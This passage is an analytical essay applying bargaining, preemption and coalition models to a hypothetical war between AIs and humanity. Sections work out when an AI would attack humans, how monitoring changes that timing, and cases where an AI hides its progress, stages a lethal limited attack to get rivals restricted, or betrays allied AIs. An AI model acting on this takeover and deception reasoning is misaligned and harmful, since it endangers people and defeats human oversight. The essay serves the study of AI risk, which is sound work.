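A *commitment problem* arises when both sides want a deal but one of them will later have a reason to break it. Powell shows that a peaceful solution exists even for a prize that nobody can divide, because the sides can hold a lottery with the same odds as the war. There can therefore be a bargaining range even when an AI's goal is worthless unless it controls the whole planet. If the AI gets the planet with probability 0.95 and humans get it with probability 0.05, both do better than by fighting, because they avoid the damage. But if humans won the draw, the AI would have to hand over a planet that it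 could still take by force.

The advantage of a surprise attack also creates a commitment problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose the AI wins with probability 0.95 if it strikes first and 0.85 if humans do. With the same costs as before, the AI would need at least 92% of the prize to prefer peace, and humans would need at least 11%. These shares add up to 103%, so no division would satisfy both sides. Fearon doubts that this problem has often caused wars by itself, since European states had lived at peace for years with the weapons they used in 1914. He thinks it more often makes other disputes harder to settle.

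Goldstein adds the problem of keeping a war limited. In his model, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. A side that escalates alone gets 0.3, and its opponent gets 0. This is a stag hunt, and with these payoffs each side should hold back if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to escalate. Human enemies have often held back using what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, which are obvious stopping places such as a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons. Goldstein argues that focal points work best when both sides have something similar to lose. AIs may have no cities or civilians to lose, and their data centres may be in the middle of human cities.

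Without focal points, a war would be worse, but it is less clear that war would be more likely. In Fearon's model, both sides have more to gain from a deal if they expect a total war. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, war becomes more likely as it becomes more destructive. Each side can try to seize part of the prize and make itself unable to withdraw. When war would be very destructive, an opponent that has not committed itself will give up more to avoid it, so both sides are more tempted to try, and war follows if both succeed.

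### A shift in power

Goldstein's remaining cause is a shift in power. AIs improve, sometimes suddenly, as developers spend more on data and computing, and they may come to improve themselves. An AI that is weak today may therefore be unable to credibly promise to respect a deal once it is strong. Some deals create the same problem because they shift power themselves. An AI becomes weaker if it accepts an off-switch and stronger if it wins the right to improve itself, so either agreement changes what the two sides can demand next.

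Powell analyses this problem with a model in which there is a prize in each period. The winner of a war takes that period's prize and all later ones. Suppose that today's prize is worth 1 and all later prizes are worth 3 in total. Humans would win a war today with probability 0.5, but a later war with probability only 0.1. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 10% of what is at stake. In the later periods, the AI makes the final offer.

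- A war today is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.4 = 1.6 to humans.
- A later war would be worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.3 = 0 to them, so the AI will offer them nothing then.
- The best peace the AI can offer is therefore all of today's prize and nothing later, which is worth 1.

Humans do better by fighting, even if the AI gives them all of today's prize. Yet both sides would do better than in war if humans got today's prize and a total of 0.8 from later prizes. Humans would then have 1.8 and the AI 2.2, while war gives each side 1.6. But the AI will gain by keeping the 0.8 once it is strong, and humans know this in advance. As Fearon points out, the declining side in such a war fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack.

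Who makes the final offer matters here too. If humans made it in the later periods, they could keep 0.6 from the later prizes, because the AI would get 2.4 by fighting for them. Peace would then be worth 1.6 to humans, the same as war. Under Powell's general condition, war is unavoidable under any bargaining procedure when the amount the rising side can secure by force grows by more than peace would save. Both amounts are 0.8 in the example, so it is borderline. If humans' later chance of winning were 0.05 instead of 0.1, they would fight regardless of who made the offers.

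Slower change makes peace possible. If the AI makes the later offers, humans have no reason to fight today as long as their later chance of winning is at least 0.3.

In this example, humans matter today because they expect to be too weak to matter later, which is the forum argument's conclusion. People who expect no share of the later settlement have a reason to fight while they still can, and an AI that understands this must deal with them now. It might slow its own growth or hand over something that it can't take back. It might also attack first, so humans can influence its decisions and still be in danger.

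This only works while humans are strong. If their chance of winning today were below 0.35, a war would be worth less than the 1 they could get in peace, and they would take the deal even though it left them nothing later. They also have to see the shift coming. If they wrongly believed that their chance would stay at 0.5, they would expect at least 1.2 from the later prizes and would accept as little as 0.4 today. An AI that hid its progress could therefore avoid war by giving them 0.4 today and nothing afterwards.

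### Remedies and replies

Goldstein proposes remedies for each cause of war. Better tests of AI capabilities, war games and research into how AIs reason would reduce disagreement about the odds of winning. Limits on how fast AIs improve, and on AIs improving other AIs, would slow the shift in power. He suggests creating focal points by separating civilian from military AIs, or by giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal for published "price lists". These might match each human city with a cluster of computers that humans would destroy if AIs destroyed the city.

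Some of these remedies work against each other. Goldstein suggests building AIs with very different designs, which would make it hard for them to act together, and tying each AI to an existing human state. But he also considers creating a democratic AI state, on the grounds that democracies rarely fight each other. Such a state would have borders that humans could respect, but AIs could also use its government to organise a war.

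The commitment problem is the hardest to remove, because a cap on AI progress is itself a promise that someone must keep. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses a related problem among human states, which may fear that a rival's AI could overpower them. One proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specification that governs an AI's behaviour. The paper acknowledges that current training methods sometimes fail to produce the behaviour developers intend, and that states cannot yet verify such claims about each other's AIs.

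Readers of the forum version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* raised three objections. One reader doubted Goldstein's assumption that human-level power is a wide middle range. If AIs pass through that range in a few months, the bargaining model will apply only briefly. But power would also shift greatly in that time, so those months could be the most dangerous.

Another reader found it unlikely that humans would form one unified side and AIs another. Goldstein replied that the argument needs only one AI, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with human states. His article describes how AIs might achieve this, for example by voting online, pooling money in cryptocurrency and using cyberattacks to punish members that disobey. His reply doesn't explain why humans would be united.

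The third objection was that nobody can negotiate with a hurricane or an asteroid, and that a disaster caused by AI might be similar. But bargaining in these models does not require talks. Mohseni notes that it requires only that each side's conduct affects the other and that the division depends on what would happen if they stopped cooperating. Unlike an asteroid, an AI that plans ahead would change course to avoid a loss. The objection is much stronger if the AI has nothing to lose, a case Goldstein had already excluded.

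### When the main opponent is another AI

Fearon's reasoning also applies to a dispute between two AIs, A and B. If each has a 0.5 chance of winning a prize worth 1 and would lose 0.1 by fighting, war is worth 0.4 to each, and settling saves 0.2 between them. The model therefore predicts a settlement unless something prevents it. The AI Safety Book's *Conflict* lists power shifts, uncertainty about a rival and prizes that can't be divided as possible causes of conflict, both between AIs and between AIs and humans. Some writers expect AIs to overcome commitment problems by reading each other's code, which a later section examines.

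If A and B settle, they can act together against humanity. Humans can then keep at most what the two AIs would together lose by conquering them. If that is 3% of the prize, humans can keep no more than they could against a single AI that was certain to win, and the rivalry between the AIs no longer helps humans.

If A and B can't settle, humans may have more to bargain with. Suppose their help would raise A's chance of beating B from 50% to 55%, and their help to B would reduce it to 45%. Having humans on its side instead of B's is then worth 10% of the prize to A, over three times what A would give up to avoid fighting them. But A might not keep a promise to share the prize, because once it has beaten B, it faces humans alone and has no reason to leave them more than 3%. Humans are again a declining power, so they would need to receive their share during the war, in a form that A could not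 take back afterwards.

Human help can also change the terms of a peace between the AIs without earning humans anything. If everyone knows that humans would join A, war becomes worth 0.45 to A and 0.35 to B. A can then demand at least 45% in a settlement instead of 40%, and it owes humans nothing because no war takes place. Something similar happens in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, where the tribe's offer of help becomes a bargaining chip between the two nations.

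The AIs may settle because of humans. Suppose a war would weaken the winner enough to give humans a 10% chance of taking the prize from it. War is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.35 to each AI, and settling saves the two AIs 0.3 together instead of 0.2. The more dangerous humans are to a weakened winner, the more the AIs gain by not fighting each other.

With three parties, the existence of a deal that everyone prefers to war no longer protects the weakest, because the other two can reach a separate agreement at its expense. Baliga and Sjöström model only two sides, but they note that when there are more than two nations, alliances can be used either to deter aggression or to carry it out.

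## Models with several AIs and a divided humanity

Premise 1 of the argument describes a war between AIs in which humanity is too weak to be one of the main sides. Few models contain several AIs or several groups of humans, and those that do differ on the role people would have in such a war. People are the first target in some of these models, while in others they are absent or on both sides.

### Attack now or wait

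The "AGI battle royale" is an informal model that first appeared on a forum. Each AI in it wants to fill the universe with one thing and will not share. A paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser are therefore enemies of each other as well as of humanity. An AI's successor is also an enemy, because if version 1 wants red paperclips and its developers adjust version 2 to want blue ones, version 1 gets nothing if version 2 wins. Developers update software often, so an AI that waits to act can expect more rivals, including the update that will replace it.

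To win everything, an AI has to defeat humans and then the other AIs. Let *P* be its chance of defeating humans if it attacks now, and *N* the number of AIs, including itself. If all AIs are equally likely to win the war between them, its overall chance is *P*/*N*. *P* grows as the AI gathers knowledge and resources, and *N* grows as people build more AIs. A successful attack stops *N* from growing because it removes the people who build AIs.

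In the example below, *P* starts at 1% and *N* at 1. In the middle column, *P* doubles every year while *N* grows by 50%. In the right-hand column, *P* grows by 50% and *N* doubles.

| Year of attack | AI improves faster than rivals multiply | Rivals multiply faster than AI improves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% ÷ 1 = 1% | 1% ÷ 1 = 1% |
| 2 | 4% ÷ 2.25 = 1.8% | 2.25% ÷ 4 = 0.56% |
| 4 | 16% ÷ 5.06 = 3.2% | 5.06% ÷ 16 = 0.32% |
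| 7 | 100% ÷ 17.1 = 5.9% | 17.1% ÷ 128 = 0.13% |
| 8 | 100% ÷ 25.6 = 3.9% | 25.6% ÷ 256 = 0.1% |

The fast-improving AI does best to wait seven years, until it is certain to defeat humans. It should then attack immediately, because *P* cannot rise further and new rivals keep arriving. The slow-improving AI does best to attack in year 0, even though its chance of defeating humans is then only 1%. It would make the same choice if *P* started at 10% or 0.001%, because its overall chance of success would still fall every year. If most AIs were like this, many attacks would almost certainly fail long before one was likely to succeed.

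An AI in this position also prefers a quick plan to a reliable one. Suppose the fast-improving AI could have a plan ready in year 3 with only a 50% chance of defeating humans. There would be about 3.4 AIs by then, so its overall chance would be 15%, more than twice the best figure in the table.

In a preemption game, each side moves early for fear that a rival will move first. Tan's *The Suicide Region* uses this kind of game to explain why the United States and China are speeding up AI investment although both acknowledge that AGI could be catastrophic. Uncertainty normally makes it worth delaying an investment, but the risk that a rival will move first can outweigh the benefit of waiting. The players are states, so the model explains why people might build dangerous AIs early but not when those AIs would attack.

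### What humans can do about it

People will notice any takeover plan at some point, and *P* is the chance that by then they can no longer stop it. *P* therefore depends on how well humans detect and respond. If better monitoring halved *P* from the start, the fast-improving AI would attack a year later and its best chance would fall from 5.9% to 3.9%. The slow-improving AI would still attack at once, with a chance of 0.5%.

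Monitoring could also slow an AI's progress so much that its rivals multiplied faster than it improved. The AI would then attack early and probably fail, instead of attacking later and succeeding. This helps humans if failed attacks do little damage, since each one warns them and gives them a reason to tighten security.

An AI could exploit this reaction. In one version of the model, the slow-improving AI arranges for a rival to carry out a limited attack that kills hundreds or thousands of people, so that governments restrict new AIs. Suppose this happens in year 3, halves *P* once, and cuts the growth of *N* to 20% a year. The AI then does best by attacking in year 13, which gives it an overall chance of about 2%, twice its chance if it attacks at once. If the restrictions took six years to arrive, the AI would do better to attack at once.

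The case for an early attack depends on the assumption that the AI places no value on living in peace. The formula gives it the same payoff, zero, for failing today and for losing to a rival in ten years. If living in peace were worth even 2% as much to it as total victory, the slow-improving AI would never attack, though the fast-improving one still would. The formula also describes only one AI's decision and leaves out the other AIs' choices, so it does not solve the game between them. All the AIs have an equal chance in the final war no matter which one defeated humanity, so each would prefer that another take the risk of attacking first.

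### Whom the AIs fight first

In the basic model, the AIs fight each other only after one of them has defeated humanity. Humans play no part in that war because they have already lost an earlier one, in which they were the main opponent. This differs from premise 1, where humans are present but too weak to matter.

The AIs might also join forces to defeat humans sooner. The model gives two allied AIs 50 each if both wait and build up their strength. If one betrays the other, it gets 51 and its victim 10, and if both attack, each gets 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the alliance breaks down, but only because betraying an ally that waits brings one point more than waiting too. If betrayal brought 49 instead of 51, it would also be an equilibrium for both to wait. Even then, an AI would wait only if it put the chance of its ally betraying it below one in eleven. An AI could also betray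 its ally by reporting it to humans, which would win their trust and remove a rival. All this assumes that the AIs cannot make binding agreements with each other.

The order of the fighting changes if a single weapon could defeat humans and all the other AIs at once. The other AIs would then want to stop whichever AI was closest to having it, and would help humans do so. Once that AI was defeated, they would all turn on the next one to get close. The AIs would still act against humans who tried to shut off the electricity grid, because that would disable all of them.

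### One AI or many

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, ask whether one superintelligence or several would end up with power. In their simplest model, the first AI prepares an attack that would permanently disable the second, while the second prepares a defence. The first AI wins if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how much later the second AI arrives. The time an AI needs after its creation before it can act at all makes no difference, because the model assumes that it is the same for both.

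Suppose the first AI needs 10 days to prepare an attack and the second needs 5 to prepare a defence. If the second AI arrives 30 days after the first, the attack is ready before the second AI can begin its defence. If it arrives 3 days after the first, its defence is ready on day 8 and both AIs survive. Because it starts late, the second AI can lose even if defence is quicker than attack.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to turn guesses about these times into probabilities. Someone fairly confident that the lag will last months and that attack and defence will take only days should put the chance of a single winner at 92% or more. In another example, where an attack takes on average twice as long as the lag and ten times as long as a defence, the chance is about 0.3%. The result depends almost entirely on these inputs, which nobody has measured for advanced AI.

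They lean towards quick attacks and slow defences, mainly because of research on cybersecurity. If a program has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find one at random, the defender has only a 1% chance of fixing the flaw the attacker found. A defender with the resources to find 95 of them would stop the attack 95% of the time. Defence may therefore have the advantage when both sides invest heavily.

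In a later version of the model, the AIs choose whether to attack. If victory is worth 100 to the first AI, leaving its rival alone 60, and a failed attack 50, it should attack when its chance of success is above 20%. If other AIs punished a failed attack so severely that it was worth 0, the threshold would rise to 60%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect AIs in the lead to attack almost always, unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

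More rivals make an attack less attractive, because an AI that wants sole control has to defeat all of them. If its chance against each is 80%, independently of the others, it has a 64% chance of defeating two rivals but only a 51% chance of defeating three. If it attacks only when its chance of winning is at least 60%, it would attack two rivals but not three. In the battle royale model, however, an AI has more reason to attack early as the number of rivals grows, because it cannot protect itself by waiting. In *The Polarity Problem*, waiting can protect an AI because a completed defence repels every attack for good.

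### Where humans fit in

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several superintelligences would be safer for humans than one. If each new AI has an independent 10% chance of sharing human values, a single winner has a 10% chance of sharing them, but the chance that at least one of twenty survivors does is 88%. The chances may well not be independent, however. If developers all use the same flawed method, either most of the AIs will share human values or almost none will. A few friendly AIs might also be too weak to protect anybody.

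They suggest that even without friendly AIs, humans might have influence as small partners in a coalition, as small states do in international politics. They also warn that humans could become a "civilian casualty" of a long war between AIs. Neither outcome follows from their model, which contains no humans. They say the model would be a poor fit for a war between humans and AIs, because a human player has no obvious lag and disempowering humanity would probably look more like a conventional war than a cyberattack that disables its target in a single strike. The model represents the war in premise 1, but it cannot show whether human help would change who wins.

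The model also leaves out bargaining. Following Fearon, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend the omission by arguing that the leading AI would still gain by attacking after its rival had made concessions. They acknowledge that large gains from trade might keep the peace.

The forum essay *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* considers rivals that stay close in capability. Its case for striking first then depends on attack being easier than defence, intelligence counting for more than material resources, and an attack needing few resources to start. The essay judges that all three conditions probably hold. The second condition matters most for humans, who begin with nearly all the factories and power stations. If material resources counted for more than intelligence, an AI with human backing could have a large advantage over a more intelligent one without it.

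RAND, a policy research organisation, has modelled when an early lead in AGI becomes permanent. The players in the model are competing blocs, which get ahead by developing AI, deploying it and reinvesting the gains. Each bloc contains both people and AIs, so the model can show which bloc wins but not whether its people still control it.

### A common threat and divided humans

Humans might not act as one player even against an enemy that threatens them all. Park and Tegmark examine this problem in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, which models a conflict between a movement to restrict AI and one to deploy it without limits.

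The first movement has *m* parts and its opponents have *n* parts. They fight one battle at a time, and each battle moves the front line by one part. A side loses when the front has passed through all its parts. Mathematicians call this process the gambler's ruin, after a gambler who bets one coin at a time until either he or the casino has nothing left.

A movement that splits also splits its strength. If the opponents are *s* times as strong in total, each of their parts is *x* = *sm*/*n* times as strong as each part of the first movement, which wins a battle with probability 1/(1 + *x*). Its chance of winning the whole conflict is

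(1 − *x*ᵐ) / (1 − *x*ᵐ⁺ⁿ),

or *m*/(*m* + *n*) if *x* is exactly 1.

A united movement wins 33% of the time against a united opponent twice as strong. Splitting the movement into two parts lowers this to 24%, and splitting it into three lowers it to 17%. Against a united opponent a quarter as strong, the movement wins 80% of the time if united and 86% if split in two. A second part lets the movement survive one more defeat but makes each defeat more likely. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best against any sufficiently strong opponent.

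The members then vote on whether to unite, and any member can veto the plan. Uniting requires each of them to give up something now, while victory would benefit them for years. For example, if a movement split in two faces a united opponent twice as strong, uniting raises its chance of victory by 9.5 percentage points. If victory is worth 100 to a member, uniting is therefore worth about 9.5 to her, and she votes for it if she has to give up 6.

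She votes against unity if she cares so little about the future that victory is worth only 50 to her today. She may also vote against it because she underestimates how much a defeat would hurt her, or even expects to gain from one. If she thinks the opponent is 100 times as strong, she expects unity to raise the chance of victory only from 0.5% to 1%, which is too little to justify the sacrifice. If she thinks the opponent is very weak, she sees no need for unity. People who are convinced that humans would be irrelevant in a war between AIs are like the member who overestimates her opponent: they see no reason to make sacrifices for unity, even if it would have made a difference.

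The veto lets the other side keep the whole movement divided with a small bribe. The member who votes for unity gains only 3.5 from it, net of the cost, so a bribe of 4 would change her vote. The veto is a stronger assumption than it needs to be, because most alliances can form without a reluctant member.

Park and Tegmark offer historical cases as preliminary support. One is Keep America Beautiful, an anti-littering group that packaging companies helped create. Its campaigns shifted the blame for waste from those companies to people who litter, and split environmentalists over which problem to tackle. Such cases show that a powerful party can benefit from dividing its opponents, but they don't show how often a common threat fails to unite people.

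The formula can also be applied to a united humanity fighting several AIs, though it was not built for this. If the AIs together are twice as strong as humanity, splitting them into ten parts raises humanity's chance from 33% to 80%. If they are 100 times as strong, the same split lowers humanity's chance from 1% to less than one in ten billion, because each AI is still ten times as strong as humanity and humans have to win ten more battles than they lose. The AIs never fight each other in this model, so it leaves out the main way their rivalry could help humans.

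### Humans and AIs on both sides

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, expects AIs to have conflicts among themselves, as humans do. He thinks future wars are more likely to set AIs against AIs, with humans split between the sides, than to set humans against AIs. The sides need not follow today's national borders. On this view, humans would take part in a war between AI coalitions as members of those coalitions.

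Barnett gives several reasons to doubt that AIs would form one bloc. Different companies train different AIs, and later training makes even related systems diverge. Two copies of the same AI might each care most about itself. He expects AIs' ability to work together to improve gradually, which would give people time to notice and respond. He also points out that a single nation, company or wealthy individual rarely holds more than 80% of the power among its peers. One critic asked why he had left out the distribution of power among biological species, where humans hold nearly all of it.

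Another critic accepted that each side might include both humans and AIs but did not find this reassuring. Rogue AIs would probably seek human allies, and the humans who opposed them would use AIs of their own. But those AIs could be misaligned too, and might not care much which side won. If so, they could change sides, or win and keep the gains for themselves.

Barnett and the critic argued over an AI that escapes from OpenAI's servers and joins North Korea. The critic considered this an alignment failure, because an AI that wanted what its makers wanted would have stayed. Barnett answered that such an AI is aligned with North Korea and misaligned with the United States, much like a person who changes sides in a war. He blames most wars on the failure of the institutions that normally keep the peace.

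The disagreement matters more for what people get after the war than for who wins it. Suppose two coalitions of humans and AIs fight, and the AIs in each have a 10% chance of sharing their human partners' goals. If sharing those goals has no effect on who wins, there is a 90% chance that the winning AIs do not share their partners' goals, even though both sides include humans. Those humans may still get something if they have property the AIs respect or skills the AIs need.

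### How the choice of players affects the result

Suppose there are two AIs, A with strength 60 and B with strength 50, and two groups of humans, each with strength 6. The stronger side always wins.

| Who fights whom | Strengths | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Both AIs against all humans | 110 and 12 | The AIs |
| A against B, with humans left out | 60 and 50 | A |
| A against B and all humans | 60 and 62 | B and the humans |
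| A and one human group against B and the other | 66 and 56 | A and its human group |

Salib and Goldstein's two-player model matches the first row, though their AI is much weaker relative to humans. *The Polarity Problem* uses the players in the second row. The third row resembles the version of the battle royale in which everyone unites against the leading AI, and Barnett expects something like the fourth. RAND and Tan go further by treating a whole bloc or state as one player, which hides any conflict between its humans and its AIs.

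The strengths are the same in every row, but humans decide the war only in the third, which two-player models cannot represent. A model that treats all humans as one player assumes a unity that Park and Tegmark show is hard to achieve. Here B can win only if both human groups join it, so A can secure victory by paying one group to stay out of the war. That group can demand payment only if the other is ready to join B, because otherwise A would win without paying anyone.

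## When a weak party matters to a coalition

Premise 2 of the argument is that adding humans to a side does not change who wins. Coalition theory, the part of game theory that studies what groups of players can achieve by acting together, lets us work out when this is true. Its models come from research on voting, juntas and alliances between states. None of the works discussed below is about AI, so applying them to AIs and humans is only illustrative.

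### Null players and the Shapley value

A *characteristic function* lists what each possible coalition can secure for itself. Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 50, 49 and 1, and a coalition needs at least 51 to win a prize worth 1. The function assigns a value of 1 to A and B together, to A and C together, and to all three. It assigns 0 to every other coalition, including B and C, whose combined strength is only 50.

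C raises A's strength from 50 to the 51 needed to win, so it is not a null player (one that adds nothing to any coalition).

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the *Shapley value* in 1953. It is the average amount a player adds to a coalition when the players join one at a time in random order.

| Order of arrival | Player whose arrival wins the prize |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
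| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A's value is 4/6, and B and C have 1/6 each. B is 49 times as strong as C but has the same value, because A needs only one of them to win and the two of them cannot win without A.

A party's strength alone doesn't determine how much it adds to a coalition. If the strengths are 60, 39 and 1, A wins alone, so B and C are both null players and add nothing, even though B is 39 times as strong as C. In the earlier example with strengths of 100, 99 and 2, any two players beat the third, so humanity's value is one third, the same as each AI's, although humanity is far weaker.

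The same calculation applies to Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences. Suppose each has a strength of 100, humanity has 1, and the stronger side wins. Humans decide the war if the AIs split ten against ten, and their value is 1/21, again the same as each AI's. If there are twenty-one AIs, they can't split evenly, and humans become a null player. Humans are also much less likely to matter if the AIs differ in strength, because two opposing groups of AIs will then seldom be within 1 of each other in total strength.

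A high Shapley value doesn't guarantee a share of the prize. In the first example, A needs only one partner. If C asks for a sixth of the prize, B can offer to help for a seventh, and C can then ask for even less. The only division that no coalition can improve on for all its members gives everything to A, so C can be relevant to the outcome and still get nothing in the settlement.

### When strength only affects the odds

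The examples so far assume that the stronger side always wins. A *contest success function* instead gives each side a chance of winning that depends on both sides' strengths. In the simplest version, a side's chance equals its share of the total strength. B then has a 49/99, or about 49.5%, chance of beating A alone, and C's help raises this only to 50%. C's Shapley value falls from 1/6 to 1%, its share of the total strength. It would also be 1% if the others had 60 and 39, so C is never a null player, but its contribution is always small.

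A more general version gives an attacker of strength *a* facing a defender of strength *d* a chance of

*a*^α / (*a*^α + *d*^α).

If α (alpha) is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. As α rises, the stronger side becomes more likely to win. C has a strength of 1 in both columns of the table below.

| α | B's chance if A has 50 and B has 49 | B's chance if A has 60 and B has 39 |
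|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% alone, 50% with C | 39.4% alone, 40% with C |
| 10 | 45.0% alone, 50% with C | 1.3% alone, 1.7% with C |
| 100 | 11.7% alone, 50% with C | almost zero either way |

A small ally can decide an even war but makes almost no difference to an uneven one when α is high, and it makes a small difference to both when α is low. Premise 2 is therefore close to true if one AI coalition is well ahead of the other, or if luck plays a large part in the war. It is false if the coalitions are nearly equal and small differences in strength decide who wins. Nobody seems to have estimated α for a war between AIs.

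α also affects whether alliances form. Skaperdas (1998), in *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, finds that two players ally against a third only if the contest has increasing returns, meaning that the allies' chance of winning together is greater than the sum of their chances separately. In the formula above, this requires α to be above 1. The two weaker players then tend to ally against the strongest, which would favour humans if they were one of the two.

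### Coalitions without binding agreements

In 2008, Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published a model of power struggles in juntas, whose members cannot make binding agreements. Members share the benefits of power in proportion to their strength. Any group stronger than the rest combined can eliminate them and divide their share. The survivors can then turn on each other, so members consider whether they would be eliminated next before they join an attack.

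Suppose humanity has a strength of 1 and two AIs have strengths of 5 and 5.5. Any two can eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two survivors would then eliminate the weaker. The weaker AI won't help the stronger one eliminate humanity because it would then be eliminated itself. Humanity won't join either AI for the same reason, so all three survive and humanity keeps 8.7% of the benefits.

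This protection disappears if the two AIs can bind themselves not to fight each other. They can then eliminate humanity safely, which raises the weaker AI's share from 43.5% to 47.6%. Humanity's survival in this case therefore depends heavily on premise 3, that AIs can make agreements humans cannot join.

Humanity's strength must also be greater than 0.5, the gap between the two AIs. If it is 0.4, humanity and the weaker AI have a combined strength of 5.4, and the strongest AI, with 5.5, can eliminate both. The gap may widen even if neither AI overtakes the other. If both AIs double their strength every year and humanity's stays at 1, the gap reaches 1 after one year and 2 after two. If both grow by 10% a year, humanity's strength stays greater than the gap for about seven years.

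With more than two AIs, a weak party may be in danger even without binding agreements. Suppose three AIs have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, and humanity has 0.5. Once humanity is gone, no AI can beat the other two together, and no two of them will attack the third, because the stronger attacker would then eliminate the weaker one. The three AIs can therefore eliminate humanity without needing a treaty to protect them from each other afterward.

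Humanity's prospects improve again if its strength is 1.5. The AIs with strengths 4 and 3 then do better by joining humans to eliminate the strongest AI. No member of this coalition could beat the other two together, so it is stable. Humans are attractive partners partly because they are weak. The AI with strength 4 would get 47% of the benefits in this coalition but only a third in a coalition of the three AIs.

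*Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) mentions a junta of four, with strengths of 20, 11, 7 and 3, in which even the weakest member survives because the other three would not be in balance without it. If the others eliminated it, the member with 20 could beat the remaining two, who have only 18 between them. The three weaker members won't attack the strongest, because the one with 11 would then eliminate the other two.

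### Adding luck and one-sided attacks

Polborn and Polborn change this model of juntas in two ways. They use the contest function with α, so the weaker side sometimes wins. They also let one player attack another without finding a partner first. The third player can then join either side or stay out. Whoever survives can fight again, and the last survivor takes the whole prize.

Both changes are bad for the weak party. Under their rules, with strengths of 1, 5 and 5.5, the peace described above breaks down at every α in the table.

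| α | Who fights first | Weak party's chance of winning the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The two strong players attack the weak one | 0.9% |
| 4 | The strongest attacks the second, and the weak one stays out | 0.1% |
| 10 | The second attacks the strongest, and the weak one joins the attack | less than one in ten million |

When α is 2, the AI with 5 still has a 45% chance of beating its rival later. It will risk that fight because its share in peace is only 43.5%. It would not join the attack on humanity if α were above about 2.7.

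When α is 4, the strongest AI attacks the second, and humans do better by staying out because they then have to win only one fight, against the survivor. Polborn and Polborn show that sufficiently weak players always stay out of such a war. They also show that the third player never joins the stronger side, because joining would put it at risk in the first fight and leave it facing the stronger opponent in the second.

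When α is 10, humans join the weaker AI and raise its chance of beating its rival from 28% to 70%. They therefore affect which AI wins, but they are almost certain to be left out of the settlement, because they have almost no chance of surviving a later fight against their partner. They would have refused to start this war, since they had 8.7% in peace. But once the weaker AI attacks, peace is no longer available, and a final fight against that AI, which has 5, is slightly less hopeless than one against its rival, which has 5.5.

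Polborn and Polborn find that stable peace among three players is rare. It requires large differences in strength between all three and a value of α that is neither very high nor very low. They cite Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus, who shared power in Rome after Julius Caesar's death. Octavian moved against Lepidus, the weakest, in 36 BC while Antony stayed out, and then defeated Antony.

Their basic model has no costs of war. They point out that such costs could keep two survivors at peace but make an attack on the third player more likely. Suppose α is 4. With humanity gone, the stronger AI would have a 59% chance of winning a war against the other AI, or could keep a 52% share of the prize in peace. If the war would destroy 15% of the prize, fighting would be worth only about 50.5% to the stronger AI, so it would keep the peace. The weaker AI could then safely help to eliminate humanity,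 as long as doing so destroyed little. The losses the AIs would suffer in fighting each other therefore endanger humans, whereas in the bargaining model the losses an AI would suffer in fighting humans protected them.

An AI might also reassure its partner by weakening itself. Polborn and Polborn cite an extension of the junta model by Fan (2019), in which players can destroy some of their own power to make an alliance credible. If the AI with strength 5.5 reduced it to 5, neither AI could eliminate the other. They could then remove humanity and each take half the benefits, more than either had before.

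### The three-way duel

In a three-way duel, or *truel*, the weakest player can be the most likely to win. Amengual and Toral's *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* describes a version in which a randomly chosen survivor shoots each turn. The shooter chooses a target and hits it with a fixed probability. The game ends when only one player is left.

Suppose A always hits, B hits 80% of the time and C hits 50% of the time. If A and B both aim at C, and C aims at B, C has only a 7.2% chance of winning. But the players can do better by changing targets.

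1. C aims at A instead of B, which raises its own chance to 8.5%.
2. B aims at A instead of C, which raises B's chance from 48.1% to 54.1%.
3. A aims at B instead of C, which raises A's chance from 24.2% to 29.0%.

In the resulting Nash equilibrium, each player aims at the better shot of its two opponents, so nobody aims at C until A or B is dead. C, the worst shot, therefore has the highest chance of winning, at 36.2%, compared with 34.8% for B and 29.0% for A.

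C's advantage disappears as its accuracy falls towards zero. In the formula given by Toral and Amengual, in *Distribution of winners in truel games*, C wins with probability

*c*(*c* + 2*a*) / ((*a* + *c*)(*a* + *b* + *c*)),

where *a*, *b* and *c* are the accuracies of A, B and C. If *c* is 0.1, C's chance is about 10%, and if *c* is 0.01, it is about 1.1%. The others ignore C at first, but C must still win a duel against whichever of them survives. If that is A, C's chance in the duel is *c*/(*a* + *c*), or about 1% when *c* is 0.01. Being ignored can save a moderately weak player, but it can't save one that has almost no chance in the final duel.

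The order of shooting can help the weak player more. If C shoots first, then B, then A, C does best by missing on purpose. *Quantum two and three person duels* explains that C is then safe until only two players remain, and shoots first in the duel that follows. With the original accuracies, C's chance of survival is 54% if it fires into the air and 33% if it aims at A. If C's accuracy is 0.01, firing into the air gives it only about a 1.2% chance.

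The truel also leaves out much of what could happen in a war between AIs. Amengual and Toral do not allow alliances. If A and B could agree to kill C first, C's chance of winning the random version would fall from 36.2% to 8.5%, even if C aimed at A. Amengual and Toral also assume that every target is equally easy to hit and that each shot can hit only one. An AI might attack humans first if they were much easier to defeat than its rival, or if a single weapon would disable both.

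### Balance-of-power theory

In balance-of-power theory, states outside a war tend to help the losing side, because a winner that absorbed its opponent could threaten them next. A small state may survive because its neighbours will not let one another take it. Some people hope that rival AIs would protect humans in the same way.

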